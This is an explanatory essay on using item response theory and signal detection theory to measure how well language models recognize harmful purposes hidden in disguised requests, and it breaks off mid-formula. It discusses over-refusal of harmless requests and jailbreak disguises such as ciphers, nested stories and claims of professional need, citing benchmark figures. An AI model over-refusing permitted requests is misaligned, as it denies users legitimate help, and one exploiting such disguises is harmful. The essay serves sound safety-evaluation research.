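# Modeling how hard it is to recognize harmful intent with item response theory

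## What item response theory estimates and how it could apply to hidden intent

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models from educational testing that use a table of right and wrong answers to estimate how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is. International school surveys such as PISA rely on it, and testing agencies use it to score people who took different versions of an exam on one scale. IRT could also be applied to AI language models, to estimate how well a request hides a harmful purpose and, separately, how well a model recognizes that purpose.

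Developers train language models to refuse requests that would help someone do harm. To check the training, an evaluator sends a model a set of harmful requests and counts the refusals. Some requests state their purpose outright, and others hide it in a story, a role-play or a claim of professional need. Suppose one model refuses 90% of one set and another model refuses 60% of a different set. The first model may be better, or it may have faced more obvious requests. An evaluator can't tell which from the two percentages alone, because each depends on both the quality of the model and the difficulty of the requests.

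Many evaluators instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that receive harmful help. A judge (a person, a rule or another language model) scores each response as safe or unsafe. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed published comparisons of these rates and found that many were not like for like. In one comparison, an attack method that scored 89% had 392 tries at each request, while the method it was compared with scored 31% on a single response to each. A request with a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. Request sets can also include requests that are not clearly harmful. One published set of 160 "harmful" requests includes a question about tips for using adult dating apps, and the most cautious model tested complied with 31% of the set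 when the requests were undisguised. Judges also make errors. In a constructed example, two systems that each give harmful help half the time receive measured rates of 46% and 60% because the judge errs differently on their outputs.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 264 harmful requests in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. They gave the models each request first in plain form and then reworked with known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. An earlier version of the benchmark found a gap of 19.8 points, but Maple and colleagues rule out comparing the two. The models, requests, attacks and judges all differ between the versions, so the smaller gap doesn't show that models became more resistant to jailbreaks.

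Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that reporting a plain average already assumes a theory, in which every question is an equally informative, noisy measure of the same ability. IRT drops that assumption and gives each question its own parameters.

### The table and the two models

The analysis starts with a table that has one row for each language model and one column for each request. A cell holds 1 if the model passed and 0 if it failed. The Stanford AIMS Lab, which publishes an online textbook on measuring AI systems, calls this table a response matrix. Each request is an item, the IRT term for a test question.

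The simplest IRT model bears the name of Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. It gives the probability of a pass as

P(pass) = σ(θ − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The symbol θ (theta) stands for ability, the number that the IRT model assigns to a test-taker, and b stands for the difficulty of the item. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, giving 0.5 at zero and approaching 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones. An item's difficulty is therefore the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of passing it, which happens when θ equals b.

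For a schoolchild, that probability is largely hypothetical, because nobody can answer the same question twenty times without remembering earlier attempts. A language model can, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, points out that an evaluator can send a model the same request repeatedly, with some randomness in its output, and count the passes.

The two-parameter model, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, trace to Allan Birnbaum's work of 1968, adds one more number for each item:

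P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)).

The symbol a stands for item discrimination, or how sharply an item separates stronger from weaker test-takers. The larger a is, the more steeply the chance of passing rises as ability moves past b. When a is small, a pass or a fail is weak evidence of ability. Item discrimination is a property of the item, not a language model's skill at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Setting a to 1 for every item gives back the Rasch model.

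IRT models of safety benchmarks seem to need a discrimination parameter for each item. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted IRT models to eight safety benchmarks and found that item discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each. Statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. Adding a third parameter for guessing, which matters in multiple-choice exams, improved the fit on only one benchmark, and only by the more lenient of two criteria.

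In a small example of the two-parameter model, three requests all have a = 1.5, a weaker language model has θ = 0, and a stronger one has θ = 1. The hardest request has b = 2, so for the stronger model a(θ − b) is 1.5 × (1 − 2) = −1.5, and σ(−1.5) is 0.18.

| Request | Difficulty b | Chance that the weaker model (θ = 0) passes | Chance that the stronger model (θ = 1) passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
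| Middling | 0 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Hard | 2 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

The stronger model's probability of passing is 0.13 to 0.32 higher than the weaker model's, depending on the request. But its odds of passing (the chance of a pass divided by the chance of a fail) are about 4.5 times the weaker model's on all three requests, because e^1.5 is about 4.5.

Now suppose an evaluator gives the weaker model only the easy and middling requests, and the stronger model only the middling and hard ones. The weaker model then has the higher expected pass rate, 66% to 50%. An IRT fit with enough requests of each kind would correct this ranking. It would estimate the difference in ability from the requests that both models answered, then use the other answers to estimate how hard the remaining requests are. IRT needs some overlap of this kind, because it cannot compare two request sets that have no requests or models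 in common.

Kang (2026) simulated this mistake on a larger scale in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*. In a scenario with eight security products, weak products faced mainly easy attacks and a third of the table was empty. The ranking by plain averages had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, while the ranking from the two-parameter model matched it exactly. But Kang generated the answers from the two-parameter model, so the simulation is evidence that the correction works when the model is true and doesn't test whether real answers follow the model.

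### Getting two sets of numbers from one table

Estimating ability requires the difficulties, and estimating difficulty requires the abilities, which looks circular. The oldest way out is to alternate. Briggs, in *Item Parameter Estimation via JMLE*, sets out the steps for the Rasch model:

1. Assume for the moment that all items are equally hard.
2. For each test-taker, find the ability at which the predicted number of passes equals the number observed.
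3. Hold those abilities fixed and, for each item, find the difficulty at which the predicted number of passes equals the number observed.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new difficulties, and stop when the numbers no longer move.

The procedure converged after five rounds when applied to 1,000 people's answers to five law school admission questions. It estimated a difficulty of −2.48 for the question that 92% of people got right and 0.62 for the one that 55% got right.

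The two-parameter model works much the same way, except that a pass on a sharply discriminating item counts for more. Two language models with the same number of passes can therefore get different ability estimates, depending on which requests they passed.

No finite ability best fits a person who answers every question correctly, since a higher θ always makes a perfect score more likely. In the admission data, 298 people answered all five questions correctly, and Briggs has to assign them an arbitrary ceiling. The same problem arises for a language model that passes every request and for a request that every model passes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped such requests before fitting. They also treated abilities as draws from a bell curve, a common refinement that keeps every estimate finite, though the estimates can still be unstable when the group of models is small.

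The answers don't determine the scale's zero point. Only the difference between θ and b enters the formula, so adding 10 to both abilities and all three difficulties in the example leaves every probability unchanged. In the two-parameter model, the answers don't determine the unit either, because doubling every θ and b while halving every a also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Analysts therefore fix the scale by convention, and many set the average ability to 0 and its variance to 1. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes an index of AI capabilities that is built on a related model and places Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that absolute values on the index are meaningless by themselves.

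An ability of zero thus usually means something like "average among the models tested", not a complete lack of ability. A difficulty of 2 is not twice a difficulty of 1, just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) also stresses that estimates for the same system may change if a different set of systems or problems is used.

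### What has to hold

These calculations rest on three assumptions about the answers.

The one-dimension assumption is that a single ability accounts for all systematic differences between test-takers. If one language model is strong in mathematics and weak in coding, and another is the reverse, each will do better than the other on some items, and a single θ per model cannot reproduce that pattern. Some versions of IRT give each test-taker several abilities, but they require estimating more numbers, which can be interpreted in more ways.

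Answers must also be independent of one another once ability is known, so a test-taker who passes one item should be no more likely to pass another than θ and the item's own parameters imply. Exam questions that share a reading passage tend to violate this assumption, since anyone who misreads the passage loses marks on all of them. Sets of disguised requests can have the same problem. Maple and colleagues produced their attack prompts by repeatedly reworking 24 original requests per category of harm, so a model that misunderstood one original could fail many of the prompts derived from it. Jo and Wilson think that current AI systems systematically violate the assumption, because wording, formatting and surrounding context shift their answers in non-random ways.

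Finally, the chance of passing must rise with ability, so a must be greater than zero. An item that weaker test-takers pass more often than stronger ones has a negative a and is usually flawed. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a project that used such clues, including negative correlation with the total score, to find faulty questions in nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where this worked best, human experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid, with causes such as ambiguous wording and wrong answer keys.

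Even when all three assumptions hold, they don't establish what θ measures. If a coding benchmark's questions had leaked into the training data, the results could fit an IRT model well while θ measured memorization rather than coding ability. The meaning of θ depends on the content of the items and on what the evaluator counts as a pass.

### Reading difficulty as obscurity

The proposal is to fill the table with requests that hide a harmful purpose to varying degrees, and to reinterpret the two main parameters. Difficulty b becomes obscurity, which is how well a request hides its harmful purpose. Ability θ becomes discernment, which is how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. The formula stays σ(a(θ − b)). In the worked example, the request at b = −1 would be thinly disguised, and both models would usually recognize its harmful purpose. The request at b = 2 would be disguised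 well enough that even the stronger model would miss its purpose about four times in five.

If this interpretation held, evaluators could compare models tested on different requests, provided the sets overlapped. They could estimate how well hidden a request's purpose is from the results of a range of models instead of guessing. They could also place a new disguise on an existing scale, and so tell whether a rise in the attack success rate came from better-hidden intent or from a model that is worse at recognizing it.

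The parameter b measures obscurity only if a pass on a harmful request means that the model recognized the harmful purpose. Refusals alone don't show this, since a model can refuse without recognizing the purpose, or recognize it and help anyway. The usual judge is also of limited use, because it scores whether the response is safe, and the model may recognize the purpose without showing it in the response.

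The table also needs harmless requests, on which a pass means that the model took the request as harmless. Without them, a model that treated every request as harmful would pass every item and get the highest discernment score. The corresponding fault in behavior is over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request, usually because it looks harmful. Maple and colleagues describe the extreme case, a system that does nothing, as "vacuously safe". Because harmless requests have no harmful purpose to hide, their difficulty, b, can only reflect how suspicious they look, and reporting it as obscurity would be a mistake.

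The closest published work to the proposal is in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, another chapter of the textbook. It applies the two-parameter model to attacks on language models, where b is the attack's strength, θ is the language model's robustness, and a pass means the language model resisted the attack. Attack strength depends on more than how well the harmful intent is hidden, since a string of nonsense characters appended to a request may well break a model's safeguards while leaving the harmful purpose obvious.

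Studies that fit these models to real safety data define a pass even more broadly. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, count any safe response as a pass and describe the resulting abilities as summaries of "safety-aligned behavior rather than correctness against a ground truth". Fonseca Rivera and colleagues count whatever each benchmark rewards, which is generally refusing a harmful request, answering a harmless one, or making a true statement in a test of truthfulness. Their scoring methods range from searching for set phrases to using another language model.

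No published study appears to have fitted an obscurity parameter and a discernment parameter directly, so arguments for and against the proposal have to rely on studies of related quantities.

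## Why a refusal does not by itself measure discernment

A model may refuse a harmful request because it recognized the purpose or because it refuses most requests that sound risky, and the refusal looks the same either way. Psychologists have a similar problem with memory tests, since a person who claims to have seen a face before may remember it or may just say yes often. They usually address this with signal detection theory, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* describes as a framework for decisions based on imperfect evidence, such as a doctor's reading of a medical test or a jury's verdict. In these cases, accuracy depends on how well the decider can tell two possibilities apart and on how much evidence the decider requires before saying yes.

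### Hits, false alarms and the refusal threshold

Applied to refusals, the theory is that each request produces some level of suspicion in the model, which refuses when that level exceeds its threshold. Harmful requests produce more suspicion on average, but the levels vary, so some harmful requests fall below the threshold and some harmless ones rise above it. The standard version assumes that the levels for harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves with the same spread. The model need not experience suspicion for the theory to apply. Cacioli (2026), who applies the theory to factual questions in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, calls the mapping "functional, not literal".

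The analysis needs two numbers. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z, the inverse of the normal distribution function, turns each share into a distance on the bell curve, in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The two measures are then

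d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)].

The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the two curves. A d′ of zero means the model refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often. The second, c, is the refusal threshold, measured from the midpoint between those centers. At c = 0, the model makes both kinds of error equally often. It refuses more readily when c is negative and less readily when c is positive.

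Suppose models A and B both refuse 84% of harmful requests, so a benchmark containing only harmful requests would give them the same score. Model A wrongly refuses 16% of harmless requests, which gives d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2 and c = 0. Model B wrongly refuses 50% of them, which gives d′ = 1 − 0 = 1 and c = −0.5. Measured by d′, model B is half as good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and it matches model A on harmful requests only because it is more inclined to refuse any request.

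Real models can differ by at least this much. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless but risky-sounding ones to models that accept both text and images. With text alone, three of the models refused about 90% of the harmful requests. The last two columns follow from the formulas above.

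| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning on | 90.7% | 22.9% | 2.06 | −0.29 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 90.1% | 40.0% | 1.54 | −0.52 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 90.1% | 63.5% | 0.94 | −0.82 |

Zhang and colleagues make the general point that an evaluator with one set of requests cannot tell a change in d′ from a change in the threshold. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applies the same two formulas to refusals, and *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) applies them to models' predictions of their own refusals. Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, a problem that perfect scores also cause in IRT, all of them add 0.5 to each count of refusals (or predicted refusals) and 1 to each count of requests.

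Including harmless requests in a test doesn't help if the evaluator averages all the results into one accuracy figure. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of when models should use a software tool. Two models had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. A safety benchmark that reports a single accuracy figure could likewise give the same score to a model that refuses too much and a model that refuses too little.

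### What harmful requests alone can reveal

IRT doesn't solve this problem if the table contains only harmful requests, even though it estimates abilities and difficulties together instead of averaging. The derivation below is original, but it uses only the formulas above and the IRT practice of placing test-takers and items on one scale. Bradley and Massof (2019), in *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses*, had already combined signal detection theory with that practice for face perception tests with visually impaired people.

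Suppose each harmful request is matched with a harmless one that asks for the same task for a different purpose and is otherwise as similar as possible. For example, both might ask for the signs that a house is empty, but one has clues that the writer plans a burglary, while the other has clues that the writer wants to make their own house look occupied. The gap in suspicion between matched requests should grow with discernment θ and shrink with obscurity b. The simplest way to write this is to set half the gap equal to θ − b, so the full gap is d′ = 2(θ − b).

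Now put the zero of the suspicion scale midway between the twins. The harmful request then lies at θ − b on average, its twin lies at −(θ − b), and the threshold lies at c. The chance of refusing the harmful request depends on how far it lies above the threshold:

z(H) = θ − b − c.

The tutorial *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) derives the same algebra from a regression that codes signal items as +½ and the others as −½. The intercept equals −c and the slope equals d′, so the predicted z(H) is d′/2 − c.

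Regrouping the terms gives z(H) = (θ − c) − b, which is the Rasch model with θ − c in place of ability. (It uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one, but the two are almost identical after rescaling.) Each model's discernment, θ, enters only in combination with its threshold, c. A one-dimensional item response model would fit such data perfectly, but its "ability" estimate would combine the two traits. Good fit is therefore no evidence that the estimate measures discernment alone, and testing more models or adding more harmful requests would not separate them.

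In the earlier example, model A has θ = 1 and c = 0, and model B has θ = 0.5 and c = −0.5, so θ − c is 1 for both.

| Obscurity b of the pair | Both models refuse the harmful request | Model A refuses the harmless twin | Model B refuses the harmless twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 98% | 2% | 16% |
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 69% |

Models A and B refuse each harmful request equally often, however well its purpose is hidden. In the last row, model B cannot tell the twins apart at all, yet it refuses the harmful one as often as model A does.

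The twins supply the missing equation. A harmless twin lies θ − b below the midpoint, so

z(FA) = −(θ − b) − c.

Subtracting the equation for z(FA) from the equation for z(H) gives 2(θ − b), and adding the two gives −2c. For model B in the first row, z(H) is 2 and z(FA) is −1, so θ − b is half their difference, 1.5, and c is minus half their sum, −0.5. The zero point of θ and b is a convention, as in any IRT model, but the threshold's zero is fixed at the midpoint between the twins.

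The analysis must also allow for two traits. If the table records correct answers, a model passes a harmless twin by not refusing it, and z(pass) for that twin is θ − b + c. A low threshold then raises the score on harmful requests and lowers it on harmless ones, and a single ability cannot represent both effects.

*Parallel psychometric and cognitive modeling analyses of the Penn Face Memory Test* (Thomas, Brown and colleagues, 2013) offers a precedent from human testing. In the test, 4,236 US soldiers studied 20 faces and then said which of 40 faces, 20 old and 20 new, they had seen. A one-trait model produced an "amalgam" that was hard to interpret. In a two-trait model, one trait mainly reflected recognizing the old faces and the other rejecting the new ones. The equations above predict this pattern, because success on old faces depends on θ − c and success on new faces on θ + c. Thomas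 and colleagues then compared the two traits with signal detection estimates for each soldier and interpreted them as memory strength and response bias. The two traits accounted for 20% and 11% of the variance in the answers, and no further trait accounted for more than 4%.

### What the separation assumes

The equations hold only if the two bell curves have equal spread. If they do, plotting z(H) against z(FA) as the threshold moves gives a line with a slope of 1. Cacioli tested three small language models on factual questions, using the probability that a model assigned to its own answer as the evidence. The slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, compared with about 0.80 in studies of human recognition memory. Suppose the slope for refusals were 0.6, and a model lowered its threshold until its false-alarm rate rose from 16% to 50%. Then z(FA) would rise by 1 and z(H) by only 0.6, so d′ would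 fall by 0.4 with no change in discernment. Cacioli's results are a reason to check the slope for refusals, but they don't provide an estimate of the error because factual recall is a different task from judging requests.

A model's threshold must also stay fixed across requests. Developers may well train a model to be warier about weapons than about fraud, which would give each topic its own c. With twins, the threshold only has to be the same within each pair, because an evaluator who samples enough responses can use the two equations to find a separate c for each pair. The test conditions must also stay the same, since Gupta and Tanwisuth find that a developer's instructions to a model shift its threshold more than its d′.

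The choice of harmless requests also affects d′. Requests that nobody would find suspicious produce few false alarms, which raises d′ even though the model is no better at spotting hidden purposes. Gupta and Tanwisuth caution that d′ depends on which requests an evaluator uses, and their own estimates changed when they restricted the set. Dong and colleagues make the same criticism of c, whose zero point is not the same across benchmarks with different mixes of examples. To address this, they compute the evidence by rule. For example, they ask whether a humidifier is a wise choice in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one, and score each case by how much closer the humidifier brings the room to normal. It would be much harder to write such a rule for how harmful a person's purpose is.

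The derivation also gives every pair the same item discrimination, a, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a varies about tenfold within safety benchmarks. If it varies here, z(H) becomes a(θ − b) − c, and data from harmful requests alone will have two dimensions. We still can't tell from those data which part is the threshold, because adding 1 to every a and adding each model's θ to its c, with matching changes to b, leaves every predicted refusal rate on harmful requests unchanged.

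The form θ − b is a simplification. When b exceeds θ, the formula implies that the model finds the harmful request less suspicious than its twin, but a model that misses the purpose entirely should treat the two alike. The equations therefore suit pairs that a model can tell apart at least slightly.

Even if every assumption holds, c may reflect more than caution about harm. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool was wise, then reversed the question to ask whether it was a mistake. Four of the 16 models tested this way were strongly biased toward the word "No", which accounted for most of their apparent reluctance to act. A model could similarly be biased toward stock refusals, and this bias would appear in the formula as a low threshold.

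Gupta and Tanwisuth say that their d′ analysis "does not directly measure a model's ability to recognize harmful requests". They count every response other than a refusal as a non-refusal, including a clarifying question or a safe alternative. A model that recognizes the harmful purpose and steers the user toward something safe would therefore count as having missed it.

### When incomprehension passes for safety

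A safety score depends on comprehension as well as on discernment and the threshold, because a model cannot give harmful help with a request it does not understand. Some disguises, such as ciphers or long nested stories, make the task itself hard to follow. A weak model may give a confused or irrelevant answer, and a judge who looks only for harmful content will score that answer as safe.

Suppose a model gives harmful help whenever it understands a disguised request and does not refuse it. If it understands a share u of the requests and refuses a share r of those, then the share of safe responses is 1 − u(1 − r). The figures below are invented for three models of increasing general ability.

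| Model | Share understood (u) | Share of those refused (r) | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 10% | 82% |
| Middling | 70% | 30% | 51% |
| Strong | 95% | 80% | 81% |

The weak and strong models get nearly the same score for opposite reasons. The middling model is better than the weak one at both understanding and refusing requests, but it scores far worse.

This conflicts with the third assumption of IRT, that the chance of passing rises with ability. The curve here falls and then rises, which the two-parameter model cannot reproduce with any value of a. The estimate of a would depend on which models the evaluator tested. Weak and middling models would give these requests a negative a, and middling and strong models would give them a positive one. An evaluator who saw the negative value might discard the requests as faulty, even though they have the most elaborate disguises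 and a study of obscurity needs them most. Perrett and Kanopka (2026), in *Measurement Induced Confounding*, point out that violations of the IRT assumptions are not fatal, because other models can accommodate them. Here, such a model would need some information about comprehension.

Harmless twins can expose the problem, but only if the judge applies the same test to the harmful and harmless requests. Suppose the judge passes a response to a harmful request if it contains no harmful help, and passes a response to a harmless request if it is not a refusal. A model that answered everything with irrelevant text would pass every item and appear to have perfect discernment. If the judge instead records whether each response is a refusal, the same model refuses neither twin, so H and FA are equal and d′ is zero, which correctly indicates that the model didn't tell the twins apart. The threshold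 is still misleading, because the model looks very reluctant to refuse when it has made no decision about harm. A small scoring rule can also have the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues count an empty answer as a refusal, which would make a model that often returned nothing look highly cautious, though only nine answers in their data were empty.

A d′ of zero also doesn't show why the model failed. The model may have understood the task but missed the purpose, or it may not have understood the task. Dong and colleagues found a comparable ambiguity among the 44 models in their study of tool use. Twelve had very low sensitivity, the study's counterpart to d′, yet some almost always approved of using the tool and others almost never did. The models that rarely approved looked cautious, but they could barely tell when the tool was warranted. To distinguish the two failures, an evaluator would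 have to record task recovery, which is whether the response shows that the model identified the request and treated it as the one to answer.

### What estimated difficulty absorbs

A request's difficulty is ambiguous in the same way as a model's ability. Suppose a request's topic or wording raises suspicion by an amount t, whatever the request's purpose. Then z(H) = θ − c − (b − t), and a fit to harmful requests alone gives b − t as the difficulty. A request full of alarming words could look easy even if its purpose were well hidden, because models refuse it for the words. Twins help here too, because if the harmless version contains the same alarming words, t raises z(H) and z(FA) equally and drops out of the difference.

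Other influences, such as disagreement about what counts as harmful, don't cancel out. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which examines how language models respond to suicidal users, notes that mentions of self-harm typically express distress rather than a wish for harmful help. If a benchmark labels such a message harmful and expects a refusal, every model that responds with support will fail the item. An IRT fit would then give the item a high b, which would look like well-hidden harmful intent when there may be none. Harmless labels can be just as debatable. The harmless set that Zhang and colleagues used includes a question about creating a convincing online persona for a prank. Some people would want a model to be careful with that question, but a refusal counts as a false alarm.

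A request in a language that most models read poorly can get a higher or lower estimate of b, even though the writer has hidden its purpose no better or worse. The models may follow the task but miss the clues to its purpose, in which case they will help and b will rise. If they can't follow the task either, they will give no harmful help, and a safety judge will record passes that lower b.

Judges also make errors, and some kinds of response are harder to score than others. In Zhang and colleagues' data, two automated judges agreed on 95.3% of about 86,000 responses when they only had to decide whether the model had refused or answered. Gupta and Tanwisuth used six categories, and one human rater agreed with their automated labels on 72 of 105 responses (68.6%). Most of the disagreements involved responses that offered safe help, which is a common way to handle a request with a doubtful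 purpose.

Such errors distort difficulty estimates most when they are more common for some requests than for others. In a human check, Cacioli's automatic scoring of factual questions was found to have missed 30.1% of the correct answers, mostly because the lists of acceptable answers were incomplete. Cacioli argues that the order of the test conditions is still sound, since the same questions appear in each. But difficulty is estimated by comparing questions with one another, so a question with an incomplete list will look harder than it is. Requests whose disguise confused the judge would also look harder than they are. Suppose models refuse 84% of the requests that use a certain disguise, and the judge mistakes a fifth of those refusals for compliance. The recorded refusal rate is then 67%, z(H) drops from about 1 to 0.44, and the estimated difficulty of those requests rises by about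 0.55, although their purpose is no better hidden.

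## Models that give recognition, willingness and obscurity separate parameters

The Rasch and two-parameter models describe each language model with one number, which combines its discernment and its refusal threshold. Psychometricians, who design and analyze tests, have developed richer models for tests that draw on more than one trait. Four kinds could apply to hidden intent: models that add a second trait, split the response into steps, explain difficulty by features of the request, or allow for failure from too much of a trait as well as too little. All four need additional assumptions or data beyond refusals of harmful requests to separate discernment from the refusal threshold.

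### Adding a second trait

The most direct extension gives each language model two traits and adds them up:

P(refuse) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d).

Here θ₁ could stand for recognition of harm and θ₂ for willingness to refuse. The loadings a₁ and a₂ measure how strongly a request draws on each trait, and d is its difficulty. Psychometricians call this model compensatory because a surplus of one trait makes up for a lack of the other. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of recognizing a person, where skill at recognizing voices can make up for a poor view of the face.

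Suppose model X has traits (2, 0), so it recognizes harm well but has only average willingness to refuse, and model Y has traits (0, 2). On a request with d = 1 that loads equally on both traits (a₁ = a₂ = 1), each model refuses with probability σ(2 − 1) = 0.73. On a request with the same d that loads only on recognition (a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0), model X stays at 0.73 and model Y drops to σ(0 − 1) = 0.27. Requests with different loadings can therefore distinguish the two models.

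The traits are hard to name because the data determine only the sum a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂, and many pairs of axes give the same sum. Turning both axes by 45 degrees moves model X from (2, 0) to (1.41, −1.41) and model Y from (0, 2) to (1.41, 1.41). The loadings of the first request change from (1, 1) to (1.41, 0), and those of the second from (1, 0) to (0.71, −0.71). Every predicted probability stays the same, but the models are now equal on the first trait, which looks like a general tendency to refuse, and differ only on the second. Both pairs of axes fit the refusals equally well, so the refusals can't show which pair separates recognition from willingness.

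Analysts remove this freedom by anchoring the axes. A one-trait Rasch model needs very little anchoring. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) fixes the scale of a multilingual one by making the difficulties average zero. With two traits, the analyst can give each an average of 0 and a variance of 1 and assume that they are uncorrelated, but must also name an anchor item that loads on only one trait, because the axes can otherwise still rotate. If the traits may be correlated, which seems likely for recognition and willingness, each needs its own anchor item.

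A bluntly harmful request might serve as the anchor for willingness, since nearly every model recognizes its purpose and only some refuse. A wrong anchor would tilt both axes without worsening the fit, so the data would not reveal the mistake. Using more anchors than the IRT model requires would make the choice testable.

Pairing each harmful request with a harmless twin provides anchors by design. In the signal detection equations for a pair, refusing the harmful request has a loading of +1 on discernment and −1 on the threshold, while refusing the twin has a loading of −1 on both. These equations are a compensatory model with one obscurity parameter for each pair. The evaluator fixes the loadings in advance, and so must trust them instead of estimating them.

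A second trait also shows up only if the tested models differ on it. The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, makes this point about factor analysis, a related method that infers traits from correlations between scores. If most models of one generation share a capability, it explains none of the differences between them, and the analysis misses it. So if the tested models all recognize harmful intent about equally well, the second trait could be unrelated to recognition, such as being more cautious about weapons than about fraud.

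### Splitting the response into steps

Compensation is a doubtful assumption for a refusal that is supposed to rest on recognition. A model that misses a harmful purpose can't refuse because of it, however willing it is to refuse harmful requests. A conjunctive model therefore multiplies the chances of two steps:

P(refuse) = P(recognize) × P(refuse, given recognition) = σ(θ − b) × σ(w − k).

The first factor contains the proposed discernment θ and obscurity b. In the second factor, w is the language model's willingness to refuse a request that it recognizes as harmful, and k is how strongly the request discourages refusal once the harm is recognized, for example with a plausible claim of professional need.

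A refusal rate alone doesn't show how often a model recognizes harmful purposes or how often it refuses the requests it recognizes. A model that recognizes 95% of harmful purposes and refuses 60% of the requests it recognizes has a refusal rate of 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. A model that recognizes 60% and refuses 95% of those has the same rate, 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. The first model would need training to act on what it recognizes, and the second would need training to recognize more. An evaluator can tell them apart only by recording recognition separately from refusal.

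In *IRTrees*, De Boeck and Partchev (2012) describe a general way to fit such steps. They draw the possible responses as a tree and give each fork its own trait and item parameters. In one example, a questionnaire asks whether a person has ever been in a certain situation and, if so, whether they felt a certain emotion. Because the questionnaire records both answers, the tree can separate how common the situation is from how strongly it provokes the emotion. They require that no two branches end in the same response. A table of refusals breaks this rule because a model that misses the purpose and a model that recognizes it and helps anyway are both recorded as "helped".

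An evaluator who records recognition separately can code each response as smaller items, one for each fork, and leave blank any fork the response never reached.

| What the model did | Recognition | Refusal after recognition | Refusal without recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized the purpose and refused | 1 | 1 | blank |
| Recognized the purpose and helped | 1 | 0 | blank |
| Missed the purpose and refused | 0 | blank | 1 |
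| Missed the purpose and helped | 0 | blank | 0 |

The last column covers a case that the simple product ignores, in which a model refuses a harmful request only because its wording is alarming. If a model recognizes the harmful purpose of 60% of requests, and refuses 95% of those and 30% of the others, its refusal rate is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.69. An evaluator who knew the 95% figure and assumed the simple product would infer a recognition rate of 0.69 / 0.95, or 73%, instead of 60%.

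A tree can also account for failures to understand a request. De Boeck and Partchev discuss skipped exam questions, which testers commonly count as wrong. Their tree has one fork for whether the person answered and another for whether the answer was correct, so that a tendency to skip questions isn't mistaken for low ability. For disguised requests, the first fork could be task recovery. A confused or irrelevant answer would then get its own branch instead of counting as a safe response.

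The software that De Boeck and Partchev use cannot estimate item discrimination, which safety benchmarks seem to need. Other software can estimate it but needs more data.

Recognition is harder to record than to code. An evaluator could ask the language model in a separate conversation whether the request has a harmful purpose, but the question itself can raise a suspicion that the request alone might not. An easier method is to compare each disguised request with a plain version of itself. If a model recognizes every plain version, its refusal rate on them measures its willingness to refuse. In the example above, the two models would refuse 60% and 95% of the plain versions. Dividing their 57% refusal rate on the disguised requests by those rates gives recognition rates of 95% and 60%. The calculation assumes that the disguise affects only recognition. A claim to be a doctor could break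 that assumption, because a model might recognize the risk but be less willing to refuse.

### Explaining difficulty by features of the request

Neither the compensatory nor the conjunctive model explains why one request is harder than another. In an ordinary IRT fit, the analyst estimates b and then interprets it as obscurity. Explanatory IRT instead predicts difficulty from properties of the requests that someone coded before looking at the answers.

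Fischer developed the approach from the idea that an item is as hard as the mental operations it requires. The resulting linear logistic test model keeps the Rasch formula but replaces each item's free difficulty with a weighted sum:

bᵢ = η₀ + η₁qᵢ₁ + η₂qᵢ₂ + …

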